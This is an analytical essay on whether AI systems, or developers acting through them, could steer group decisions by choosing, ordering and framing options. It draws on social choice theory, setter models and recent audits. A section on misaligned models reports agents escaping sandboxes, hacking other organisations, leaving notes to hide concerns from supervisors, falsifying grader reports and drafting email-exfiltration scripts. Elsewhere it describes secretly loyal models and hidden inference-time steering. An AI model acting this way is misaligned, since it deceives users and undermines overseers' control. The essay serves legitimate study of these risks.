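# Could AI systems gain influence by controlling agendas and frames?

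## What agenda control is and how it differs from persuasion

Agenda control is influence over a decision through the choice, order or wording of the options and questions. Unlike persuasion, it works without changing anyone's preferences. Committee chairs, clerks and party leaders have long practised it, and AI systems now do some of the same work when they summarise debates, sort comments and draft lists of options. This raises the question of whether a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend), or a developer acting through its own system, could gain real influence without arguing for anything.

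Suppose a town must decide what to do with an empty school building. Several hundred residents send in comments before the meeting, and the clerk asks an AI assistant to turn them into a short list to vote on. The assistant returns three options: sell the building to a housing developer, convert it into town offices, or knock it down for a park. The list omits reopening the school, which many residents had asked for. The clerk is short of time and prints the list unchanged, and those at the meeting choose the offices.

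The assistant changed the agenda, which is the set of options a group considers and the order in which it decides on them, without ever arguing for the offices. It could also have tried persuasion, with a memo meant to change what residents believe or value. Or it could have supplied a frame, a description of an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others in the background. Frames work through salience, which is how prominent an issue or consideration is in someone's mind when they judge or choose.

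For example, an imaginary resident rates each option from 0 to 10 on two matters, the town's budget and whether the site stays in public hands, and then averages the two ratings.

| Option | Budget | Public hands | Average, equal weights | Average, budget weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the school | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.75 |
| Town offices | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Sell to a developer | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
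| Park | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Left to herself, she gives both matters equal weight and wants the school back. Persuasion, honest or dishonest, changes her ratings. If a memo convinces her that the classrooms need very expensive repairs, her budget rating for the school drops from 3 to 0, its average falls to 5.0, and the offices now lead. Framing changes how much weight she gives each matter. If the ballot paper opens with two sentences about the town's deficit, her ratings stay the same, but she gives the budget more weight and votes to sell. Agenda control, as in the assistant's list of three, changes none of the numbers in the table. It leaves her favourite off the ballot, so she votes for the offices, her second choice.

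These distinctions are less clear in real cases. A resident who sees only three options may conclude that hardly anyone wanted the school, so the omission changes a belief as well as the ballot. The phrase "release the site for new homes" both names an option and frames it. People also disagree about what a preference is. The sentences about the deficit changed a resident's preferences if the word means her ranking of the options, but not if it means her underlying ratings. One practical way to separate the effects is to ask people, before and after, to rate all four options and say how much weight they give each consideration. If the ratings change, persuasion is at work, and if only the weights change, framing is. If neither changes but the result still differs from what a full list would have produced, the difference is due to agenda control.

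### Riker's word for it

The American political scientist William Riker studied manoeuvres of this kind for much of his late career. His *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), which the Cato Institute's *populist political choices are meaningless* reviews as a classic, set out the social choice theory he drew on, the study of how a group's choices relate to its members' preferences. *The art of political manipulation* (1986) told twelve stories of political strategy, including Lincoln's debates with Douglas. Riker called the art heresthetic, which means winning by restructuring a choice instead of by persuading. *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, by Drew, Endo and Noguchi, traces the word to a Greek verb for choosing. Riker (1991) wrote that "Rhetoric is persuasion", whereas with heresthetic conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all".

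In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, his address to the American Political Science Association, Riker (1984) sorted options into nested sets, which are what can be restructured. The widest set holds everything possible, including options that ideology rules out, such as a hereditary president, which the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 never considered. Within it are the feasible options, and within those are the options that people discuss or vote on. In a later passage, quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, Riker described politicians forming this last set out of the "misty swamp" of things people talk about. Reopening the school was feasible, and residents had talked about it at length, but it dropped out of this last set somewhere between the comments and the ballot.

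Riker argued that in real politics the list of options keeps changing while people decide, whereas textbook models of decision usually take it as given. He noted that in 1787 the delegates devised the winning method of choosing a president only after rejecting most of the alternatives. Someone who can add, drop or reword options along the way may therefore be able to influence the outcome even when every participant's preferences are fixed.

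Heresthetic is broader than agenda control. Drew and colleagues list three kinds in Riker's work: control of the agenda, manoeuvres in the voting itself (such as vote trading), and control of dimensions, or the ways of looking at an issue. In their example, supporters of merging local councils present it as a matter of efficiency, while opponents present it as a loss of local identity. This third kind comes close to framing. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (*Policy & Politics*, 2018) makes the link directly, arguing that policymakers who have failed to persuade the public can still win if a new frame leads people to apply attitudes they already hold but had not yet connected to the policy.

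### Keeping matters off the agenda as a form of power

Two decades before Riker's books, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised their colleagues for studying power in American towns by looking at open decisions and recording who won. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argued that this method misses a "face" of power called nondecision-making, which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This need not be deliberate. Their essay of the previous year, *Two Faces of Power*, held that a group has power if it "consciously or unconsciously" raises barriers to the public airing of conflicts, as quoted in a student blog's notes (*bacharach and baratz two faces of power*, 2007). Steven Lukes added a third face in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In Bahrami's (2025) summary, Lukes's three faces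 are making decisions, setting the agenda, and shaping what people perceive, want and believe. The missing school option is an example of agenda-setting, while framing is closer to shaping perception.

Agenda control has been hard to fit into the definitions used to describe it. In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz reserved "power" for cases where one party knows what the other wants and gives way for fear of a sanction. They classed manipulation as a form of force, since its victim has no choice about what to do. The town meeting fits neither definition well, because nobody threatened the residents and they chose freely, though from a list that somebody else had shortened.

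*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raised the sharper objection that the concept fails to separate covert control from a general "mobilization of bias", the standing tendency of a community's rules and habits to favour some issues over others. The same objection applies to AI. A ballot paper that omits the school looks the same whether someone set the assistant to favour a sale or an office conversion, or the assistant merged every comment about the school into a vague heading about public use and then dropped the heading.

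### Three claims and what would test them

The worry about AI systems controlling agendas combines claims about effectiveness, detection and position. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

The effectiveness claim is that controlling the agenda and the frame can move a group's decision further than open persuasion can. The shift is measured from the decision the group would have reached with the full list of options and an even-handed description. The best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign groups to a doctored list, a loaded description, an open argument for the same outcome, or no intervention, and then count how often the favoured option wins. The claim would be supported if the list or the description produced a larger shift than the open argument. It would be weakened if groups tended to restore the missing option themselves, or if a frame stopped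 working once somebody offered a counter-frame, a rival description that emphasises different considerations.

Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Riker chose his stories because the results were surprising, so they cannot show how often such manoeuvres succeed. Drew and colleagues, who defend him, report that critics have disputed some of his facts and that later empirical work has been inconclusive. *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein and Shvetsova, 2002) discusses the suspicion that the whole body of work was the "idiosyncratic" product of one gifted man. Adoption rates can also mislead. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. By this rule, a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like gets them all passed but has no power over Congress. Similarly, an assistant whose lists are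 always accepted unchanged may just be good at guessing what clerks want.

People are said to find this kind of steering harder to spot than open advocacy, but that may depend on who is looking and what records they can see. Anyone can read a memo in favour of a sale and answer it, whereas a ballot doesn't show which options were left off. However, the residents' comments are still in the clerk's files, where someone could count them. It also matters whether people want to establish that a list is slanted or that somebody intended the slant, a distinction emphasized in the 1975 critique.

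Lukes, as Bahrami quotes him, held that "power is at its most effective when least observable". The danger in assuming this is that silence then counts as proof. If nobody complains about the town's ballot, someone who assumes it will conclude that the steering worked. Bahrami similarly writes that people under AI-mediated governance are often unaware of their own subjection, but presents this as part of a conceptual framework, not as a measured result. Testing the claim requires a slant whose size is known in advance. Researchers would plant an omission, a loaded description or an open argument of similar strength, and compare how many participants notice each. The claim fails if participants notice the omission as readily as the argument, or if auditors who have both the comments and the list reliably find the omission.

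The claim about position is that an AI system is well placed to steer in this way. To do so, it has to work at the point where options are drawn up, and people have to adopt its drafts without much checking. It also helps if they think it is neutral. Drew and colleagues recount Riker's advice that a new dimension does better when a "non-political friend" introduces it, since reporters who suspect a manoeuvre but cannot prove one have to cover it in neutral terms. Surveys and experiments can test whether the public sees an AI assistant as that sort of friend.

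Researchers are designing AI systems for roles that could let them shape a group's agenda and how it frames issues. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) sorts the roles that AI takes in group decisions into moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. Only debating consists of open argument, and mediation works partly by reframing what people say to one another. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) proposes conversational systems that help a group understand its options and explain why one of them may suit the group as a whole. These roles and proposals show that the opportunity for influence exists, but a count of how often clerks, chairs and managers pass on AI drafts unedited would be much more informative.

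Safeguards against persuasion can leave room for agenda control. The AI aid in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) must not advocate for or against a policy, praise or criticise a user's stance, or nudge anyone towards a less extreme view. The town's assistant could have followed all of these rules and still left out the school.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model that facilitated group decisions encouraged more balanced discussion of the options, which is the opposite of narrowing an agenda. Participants valued its help in gathering and organising information but found it more distracting than a human facilitator. The paper adds that even coverage may be a poor use of time when a group is in a hurry, and that the facilitator should then quickly drop clearly inferior options. A facilitator that did this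 would also decide which options count as inferior.

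## Who could steer through an AI system, and from what position

The assistant could have dropped the school from the town's ballot for several different reasons. It might be a misaligned model, and the omission might have served an aim of its own. The company that built it, or the firm that sold it to the town, might have set it to favour development. Its training text might have contained far more about converting empty schools than about reopening them. Or a property company might have published dozens of web pages on the site's commercial promise, which the assistant found when it searched for background. If the same thing happens in list after list, the result is slant, a consistent difference in one direction in what a system includes, omits, stresses or words favourably, whatever its cause.

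One bad list affects one meeting. For an AI system to influence collective decisions more widely, a deliberate aim or a habit of the model has to keep biasing its drafts towards the same outcome. The system needs discretion over what it drafts, as the clerk's assistant had, and users who check little of its work. The bias has to be consistent across many separate conversations, because a bias towards selling in one town and towards parks in the next would largely cancel out. Both the person reading a given draft and whoever maintains the system must also fail to correct the bias.

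| Source of slant | What keeps the direction steady | What gives it discretion | What aligns separate conversations | What has to fail for it to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model | An aim that outlasts a single task | Users who delegate drafting and check little | The same aim in every copy of the model | The developer's tests and monitoring |
| Developer or operator | Instructions, training or runtime settings | Control of a product that people rely on | One configuration for all users | Outside audits, leaks, complaints |
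| Training data | A habit learned from text, with no aim behind it | Users who delegate drafting and check little | One model, or several trained on similar text | The developer's attention |
| Outsiders | A campaign or firm that keeps publishing | The model's reliance on web pages | The same pages behind many answers | Rival pages, filtering of sources |

### Developers and operators

Developers, and the operators who build products on their models, could steer through an AI system most easily, because they can change a product's configuration when they like and largely decide who may inspect it. A developer-directed AI is a system that such a company has set to favour certain outcomes without telling users.

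Researchers have traced one measured slant to a single line of a company's instructions. The social network X offers a button called "Explain this post", which passes a post to Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and returns three one-sentence points of context. X publishes the template it uses for this. The template contains four guidelines, including one to supply only context and backstory, one to bring in scientific studies, and one to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who disapproves.)

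In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, through the published template five times each. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it, 10% opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers to the same post, the researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38 points). The gap in how often Grok contradicted posts was 4 points.

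They then removed the guidelines one at a time. The one about mainstream narratives added about 20 points to the difference in support, which was most of the gap, and without it neither gap was statistically significant. This suggests the gap didn't arise only because pro-life posts in the sample were easier to support with context, since it should then have remained after they removed the guideline.

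The audit covers one topic and one version of Grok, and the team ran the template through xAI's programming interface instead of pressing the live button. It measured what Grok wrote but didn't test whether readers changed their minds. It can't establish what X intended. The quoted part of the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and a company could write it to make answers less conventional without foreseeing which way they would tilt on that subject. The guideline wasn't secret, although few people who press the button are likely to have looked it up.

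Publication allowed outsiders to find the line, but it doesn't oblige X to remove it. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would require its removal either. The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or voting, and a feature that explains posts has a different stated purpose.

Grok's position inside X gives such choices unusual reach. In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, Kirschenbaum (2026) writes that users ask it during arguments whether a claim is true, and that its replies then circulate like any other post. He also quotes Musk's plan for Grok to read every post, over 100 million a day, and show users what they would find interesting. That would give one model influence over both which issues people see and how those issues are described. The essay is a polemic, and it asserts that Grok is an intentional instrument without documenting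 the intention. Kirschenbaum concedes that Musk's notoriety makes Grok a rather blunt weapon, and suggests worrying about less obvious cases, such as a doctor's diagnostic software tuned to an insurer's model.

### Steering at the moment of generation

A person could at least find and read an instruction in a template. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) formally describes a kind of steering that needs no such instruction. It happens at inference time, when a trained model is producing an answer, and leaves the model unchanged.

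A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a probability and then drawing one. An operator can step in between those two operations and adjust the probabilities:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ × s(w))

Here P(w) is the model's own probability for the word w, s(w) is a score for how well that word suits the operator's purpose, and λ sets how strongly the operator applies that score. The symbol ∝ means the operator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

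Suppose a model has written "The new rules would bring" and gives "protection" a 50% chance, "costs" 30% and "delay" 20%. The operator picks a score that doubles only the weight of "costs". The weights are now 50, 60 and 20, and after rescaling "costs" has a chance of about 46%, "protection" 38% and "delay" 15%. The most likely sentence is now about costs instead of protection. The model can still produce all three words, so a user won't run into the gap that a banned word leaves, and the answer can still be accurate in every detail.

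Camargo then proves that an operator can reach any set of probabilities in this way, provided that it uses only words the original model might have produced. If Q(w) is the probability the operator wants, setting s(w) to log(Q(w)/P(w)) divided by λ yields exactly Q. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell a steered model from one whose training gave it 46, 38 and 15 to begin with. Repeated questioning may still reveal a slant, but it can't show which part of the system is responsible. The Grok audit avoided this problem because X had published its template, so the researchers could remove one line and see what changed.

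Such steering could be much more selective than a general instruction. An operator could apply it only to chosen topics, leaving the system's other answers unchanged, or vary its strength according to each user's estimated receptiveness. Camargo also notes that the settings can change while the model's name stays the same, so an operator could tilt the system's answers for the weeks before a vote and then restore the original settings.

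The techniques already exist, since text watermarking uses the same kind of adjustment, nudging the choice of words to hide a statistical signature in AI output. But the paper is a conceptual argument by one author at a consultancy, with no experiment, and it states that it does not establish that any major provider steers political or commercial answers in this way.

### Secret loyalties

Someone could also build the slant into the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an AI company executive or some other powerful person. Kwon and colleagues' summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused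 the loyalty intentionally. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses a narrower definition, in which the loyalty is also hidden from the AI developer. Under that definition, a slant that a company's leadership had jointly agreed on would not count, but one that an executive hid from colleagues would.

Loyalties also differ in breadth. A model with a narrow loyalty takes a fixed action when it meets a particular trigger, such as praising one firm whenever a password appears, while a model with a broad loyalty looks for chances to help its principal in every interaction and judges for itself how to do so. Agenda control would mostly require a broad loyalty, because town meetings, committee papers and consultation summaries present different options each time. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers have trained narrow loyalties into open models,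 and that audits relying on the models' answers failed to find them. It says it is an open question whether anyone can build a broad loyalty with present methods.

Grok 4, the summary's example from a deployed system, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions in July 2025. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that explanation is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under the definition, because nobody put one there. Users who asked those questions would still have received answers shaped by Musk's opinions.

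*AI Integrity* (2026) lists several kinds of actor that could tamper with a model's training. States can hack a developer or recruit its staff, and insiders already have access. Terrorists would probably be limited to planting material in public datasets. The list also includes misaligned AI systems with access to training infrastructure, so one model could in principle introduce a hidden slant into another.

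### Slant that nobody intended

Training data can produce a steady slant that nobody intended. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had models from five families polish people's posts, the models mostly shifted opinions in similar directions, possibly because developers train them on much the same internet text. Such a slant meets the consistency requirement without planning, because the model brings the same learned habits to every conversation. A developer who wanted the school sold could increase the pressure before the meeting, but a slant learned from old documents affects crucial and trivial votes alike. Developers have no motive to protect such a slant once they know of it, but they may also have little motive to look for it.

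It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI system's bias comes from its owner, its users or its training. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said people had tricked it. Kirschenbaum writes that many suspected training on human feedback had taught it to flatter, and he quotes a journalist who took the episode as plain evidence of manipulation by the owner.

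### Outsiders who shape what a model reads

Chatbots now search the web to answer questions about current events, so people with no access to a model can influence what it tells others. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature in 2026. Lloyd found that chatbots had only basic facts about him. When asked whom to support in the primary, one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign site, the chatbot's answer turned in his favour. He had followed advice from CampSight, a tool launched that June by a progressive group that recruits young candidates. CampSight rated his website and his presence on Wikipedia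 and Ballotpedia as inadequate, and suggested starting Reddit threads for chatbots to draw on.

The same report describes a test by Caucus AI, a firm that tracks what chatbots tell voters about candidates, in which new material on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. Larger campaigns could do much more than tidy up a biography. A Reuters story from October 2026, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, described a strategy document written for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenging the governor of Massachusetts. It proposed creating hundreds of policy pages suited to chatbots, buying placements on websites that the models already cite, and producing content for Reddit and YouTube. The document also proposed tracking how the main chatbots answered political questions and altering the material until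 the answers reflected the candidate's platform.

The pitch shows only what one consultancy wanted to sell, not that the campaign bought it (the campaign did not reply to Reuters) or that it would have worked. Lloyd's experience is weak evidence too, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. His case was also probably easy, since hardly anything else about him was available to contradict the new page. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told the Times that the models change so unpredictably that the process is difficult to control.

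The potential audience is large, though its size is uncertain. Caucus AI estimated that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from AI. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about a quarter of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote, which would be several times as many people.

Political campaigns can publish pages for chatbots to find. Their purpose is obvious, and they can continue for as long as they can pay for it. But they don't control which material a chatbot selects, and the opposing campaign can publish pages too.

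### Misaligned models

By late 2026 there were many documented cases of models acting against their developers' wishes. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, several of OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that British evaluators also found agents built on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online and showing signs of deception.

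Some of the deception happened in internal training and testing. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes for its later selves during training, including advice to "Be transparent only if asked" and not to mention a potential concern. An unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on 27 occasions telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. Another model invented earnings figures for a California county. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by October. In the latest, a model used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had drafted scripts to copy outgoing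 email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

None of these reports describes a model trying to influence a group's decision by choosing its options or framing its question. The notes about what not to mention come closest, since the town's assistant also removed the school by leaving it out. But those notes were meant to hide the model's own mistakes from the people supervising it. Even the agents that wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant public German wiki were using it to leave messages for one another.

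The documented aims of AI models are also poorly suited to agenda control. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack by saying that the models were trying to solve the evaluation. A model that aims to score well or win approval would give each clerk whatever list that clerk was likely to accept, so its errors would vary from clerk to clerk. To steer decisions generally, a model would need a preference about their outcomes that persisted from one user to the next. The notes models wrote to themselves do suggest one way a disposition could carry over between tasks.

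The list is a weaker guide to how often models steer than its length might suggest. OpenAI discloses incidents voluntarily, and its disclosures are more likely to cover acts that leave traces, such as a download or an uploaded file, than a one-sided summary. Even when acts leave traces, correcting the record can be slow. In mid-October OpenAI added four incidents from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September.

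Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, has since agreed to examine whether selected OpenAI models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its findings would bear on agenda control if the tests included work like the clerk's, where a model summarises comments and drafts options for a decision and has some reason to prefer a particular outcome.

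## How the choice and order of options can decide a vote

A model with a reason to prefer one outcome could leave rival options off the list, as the clerk's assistant did with the school. Sometimes it could get that outcome with every option on the list, by choosing the order of the votes. When a group votes on options two at a time, the order can settle the result even if everyone votes for what they like best.

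The smallest example has three voters and three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to one of the others. This is called a majority cycle.

Suppose the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option. Everyone votes sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two they prefer. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order (the agenda-setter) can make any of the three win.

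Voters who look ahead vote differently. If B meets C first and the winner meets A, everyone can predict that A would beat B but lose to C in the final vote. A first-round vote for B is therefore in effect a vote for A. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so they both vote for C, and C wins, although voter 2 likes B best. If A meets C first and the winner meets B, A would beat B in the final vote, but C would lose to B. The first round is therefore in effect a choice between A and B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A, so A wins.

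The agenda-setter still controls the result, but she has to know whether people vote sincerely or look ahead. Suppose she has the same preferences as voter 1 and wants A. If voters are sincere, she should bring A in last. If they look ahead, that order gives her C, the option she likes least, so she should bring B in last instead.

She also needs the cycle, because if one option would beat each of the others in a straight vote, sincere voters will choose it in any order of pairwise votes. Once it enters the voting, it wins every remaining vote. Theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) cites a 1977 result by Miller that voters who look ahead will also choose it under any agenda that includes it. If most of the town's residents had preferred reopening the school to each alternative, nobody could have defeated it by reordering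 the pairwise votes, only by leaving it off the ballot.

### Other procedures, and the work of finding a winning agenda

Legislatures in the United States, Britain, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure, in which members vote on two options at a time and the winner goes on to face the next option. Many other European countries, including Germany and Denmark, use the successive procedure, in which the chair puts the options to a vote one by one and the group adopts the first that a majority prefers to all the remaining options.

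The successive procedure can defeat even a Condorcet winner. In an example from *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025), one voter ranks four options a, b, c, d, another ranks them d, a, b, c, and a third ranks them b, c, a, d. Option a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if the chair takes the options in alphabetical order, only the first voter accepts a, because the other two each prefer an option still to come. The group then accepts b, which two of the three voters prefer to both c and d. If the chair had put a last, it would have won.

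Researchers have asked whether the difficulty of computing a winning agenda might protect groups from manipulation. Yang studied a controller who tries to make an option win or lose by adding or deleting other options. A computer can solve these problems quickly under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, computer scientists doubt that any method can solve them quickly in every case. Yang adds that, in experiments, election problems thought to be hard have often been easy to solve on realistic cases.

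This offers little protection to a town meeting, because its list of options is short. Six options can come in 720 orders and ten in about 3.6 million, and an ordinary laptop can try them all. It is harder to know how the voters rank the options. A chair usually has to guess, but an AI system that has read several hundred residents' comments can probably make a decent estimate.

### Take it or leave it

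An agenda-setter who can make only one proposal can still move a group far from what its members want, even without a voting cycle. In *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed a setter who puts a single proposal to a majority vote, with the status quo remaining if the proposal fails.

Suppose voters are choosing a budget from 0 to 100, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to her own ideal. The median voter, who has half the other voters on each side of her, wants 50, and the setter wants 90. If the current budget is 20, the median voter is 30 points from it. She will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 points away, assuming she votes yes when two options are equally close. Everyone who wants more than she does will vote yes too, so 80 passes.

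| Status quo | Highest budget the median voter accepts | Setter's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 60 | None | 60 |

The setter has more power when the status quo is worse for the majority. She gets everything she wants when the status quo is 5, and very little when it is 45. In the last row she does best by proposing nothing, because she dislikes any change that a majority would accept. In all four cases a majority would have preferred 50 to the outcome, so anyone allowed to propose it as an amendment would have won.

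By the same arithmetic, describing the status quo can influence the result. If an assistant's briefing convinced voters that rejection would cut the budget to 20, when it would really leave it at 45, they would pass a budget of 80 instead of 55. That would be persuasion by a false claim, which a resident could check against the accounts, but it wouldn't change any voter's ideal budget or require the assistant to argue for the proposal.

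Voters who are unsure what they are voting on may do even worse. Lupia (1992) showed that in referendums, under certain conditions, when one setter has sole control of the agenda and voters are at all uncertain, they end up choosing between the status quo and the setter's own favourite. The setter would propose 90 instead of 80, probably because a more moderate proposal wins extra votes only if voters can tell that it is more moderate.

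The model's predictions depend on strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. He wrote that to predict anything, one has to specify what the setter and the voters want, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what.

### Several issues and repeated proposals

When options lie on a single scale, the median voter's ideal beats every other option. That protection usually disappears when options differ in two or more ways, for example in cost and in how much of the site stays public. In 1976 the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, if voters judge options by distance from their ideals and no option beats all the others, a setter can start anywhere and reach any outcome she chooses, even one that every voter dislikes. She does this through a chain of proposals, each of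 which a majority prefers to the one before. The result assumes that people vote sincerely at each step and that only the setter proposes. If members can move amendments freely, any of them can restart the chain, so the setter can't hold the group to her chosen outcome. An option that beats all the others also stops her, because no majority will vote to replace it. But such an option is rare with several dimensions, and a politician can sometimes add a dimension by raising a new issue.

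Looking ahead often isn't enough to protect voters from an agenda setter, even though it lets them refuse a first step that would lead to an outcome they dislike, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, one setter makes a sequence of proposals, adapting each to the policy left in place by earlier votes. Although the voters look ahead and the setter can't bind herself to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing), whatever the initial policy.

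An invented example shows how foresight can fail to protect a voter. A chair and two members, Ana and Ben, share 100 coins. The chair has 40, Ana 25 and Ben 35. Only the chair may propose a new division, two rounds of voting remain, and a proposal needs two of the three votes to pass. Ben can see that if the first proposal fails, the chair will buy Ana's vote, which is cheaper than his, by offering her 26. The chair will then keep 74 and leave him nothing. So when the chair first proposes 75 for herself, 25 for Ana and nothing for Ben, Ben votes in favour, because his vote will then be the cheaper one. In the second round the chair buys it with one coin and ends up with 99.

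Ali and colleagues' result depends on a condition they call manipulability. Roughly, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority prefer. They show that this holds in many rich settings, including the division of money. It fails in the budget example because no majority wants to leave 50. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), claims to overturn the conventional view that voters' sophistication alone limits a setter's power. However, the proof assumes perfectly calculating voters, and few people on real committees reason like Ben.

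The setter's power depends on being the only one who proposes, so one remedy is to let several members make proposals. In Gersbach and Valkanova's scheme, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round, and the group votes on it against the previous winner. If the options lie on a single scale and the spread of opinions meets some conditions, the median option wins after a few rounds, often two. A member who proposes something extreme risks the next proposer pulling the result to the opposite side, so most early proposers do better by offering the median.

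Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, studies a procedure in which each member must choose between proposing and voting. With an odd number of members, it is an equilibrium for only the median member to propose, since the others would rather keep their votes. With an even number, the outcome can be extreme. If four members hold positions −4, −3, 3 and 4, the two at the ends may both propose, and a coin toss then decides between their proposals.

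Both schemes rely on proposals coming from people who want different things. If all the members asked the same assistant to draft their proposals, they could end up with a single agenda-setter again.

### The flying club

Two American academics, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) recounts how they tried to get the kind of fleet they wanted through the agenda, the series of votes by which the club would narrow down the possible fleets. The club chose the kind of fleet they wanted.

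The case is striking because the decision was real and the members would have to fly the planes. But there was no comparison group, so the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Laboratory work followed, and *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision "by controlling only the agenda". It adds that nobody yet knew how wide that range was or exactly which principles explained the influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) then designed an experiment that gave members more room to discuss and interact, which might have let them notice the agenda's influence and work around it. The agenda was still a predominant factor in what groups chose.

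Steering the outcome didn't require hiding anything from the club's members, who heard every question as it came to a vote. To notice the steering, a member would have had to realize that a different series of questions would probably have produced a different fleet, which meant knowing how the others ranked the planes. Levine and Plott knew more about those rankings than the members did, and they later revealed the plan themselves by publishing it. One meeting can't show how often a group would catch an agenda-setter who didn't disclose the plan.

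### What AI assistants and facilitators get to decide

People rarely ask an AI assistant to write a formal agenda, but they often let it ask the questions. A question such as "Do you want something formal or casual?" splits the options into groups, and the answer rules out all but one group, much as the club's votes did.

Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model this process mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation*. The three work at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, and did much of the research while at Google. In their model, the assistant has its own preferences and the user doesn't yet know how much she likes each option. The assistant splits the options into groups, and the user learns only how appealing each group is on average. She picks the group with the highest average, which the assistant splits again, until one option is left.

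The resident who rated the four uses for the school building gave the school an average of 6.5, the offices 5.5, the sale 5.0 and the park 4.0. Suppose she hasn't yet thought the options through, and the assistant asks, "Would you like town offices, or something else?" The offices score 5.5 and the other three uses average about 5.2, so she takes the offices. If the assistant had asked about the school first, she would have compared 6.5 with an average of about 4.8 and taken the school.

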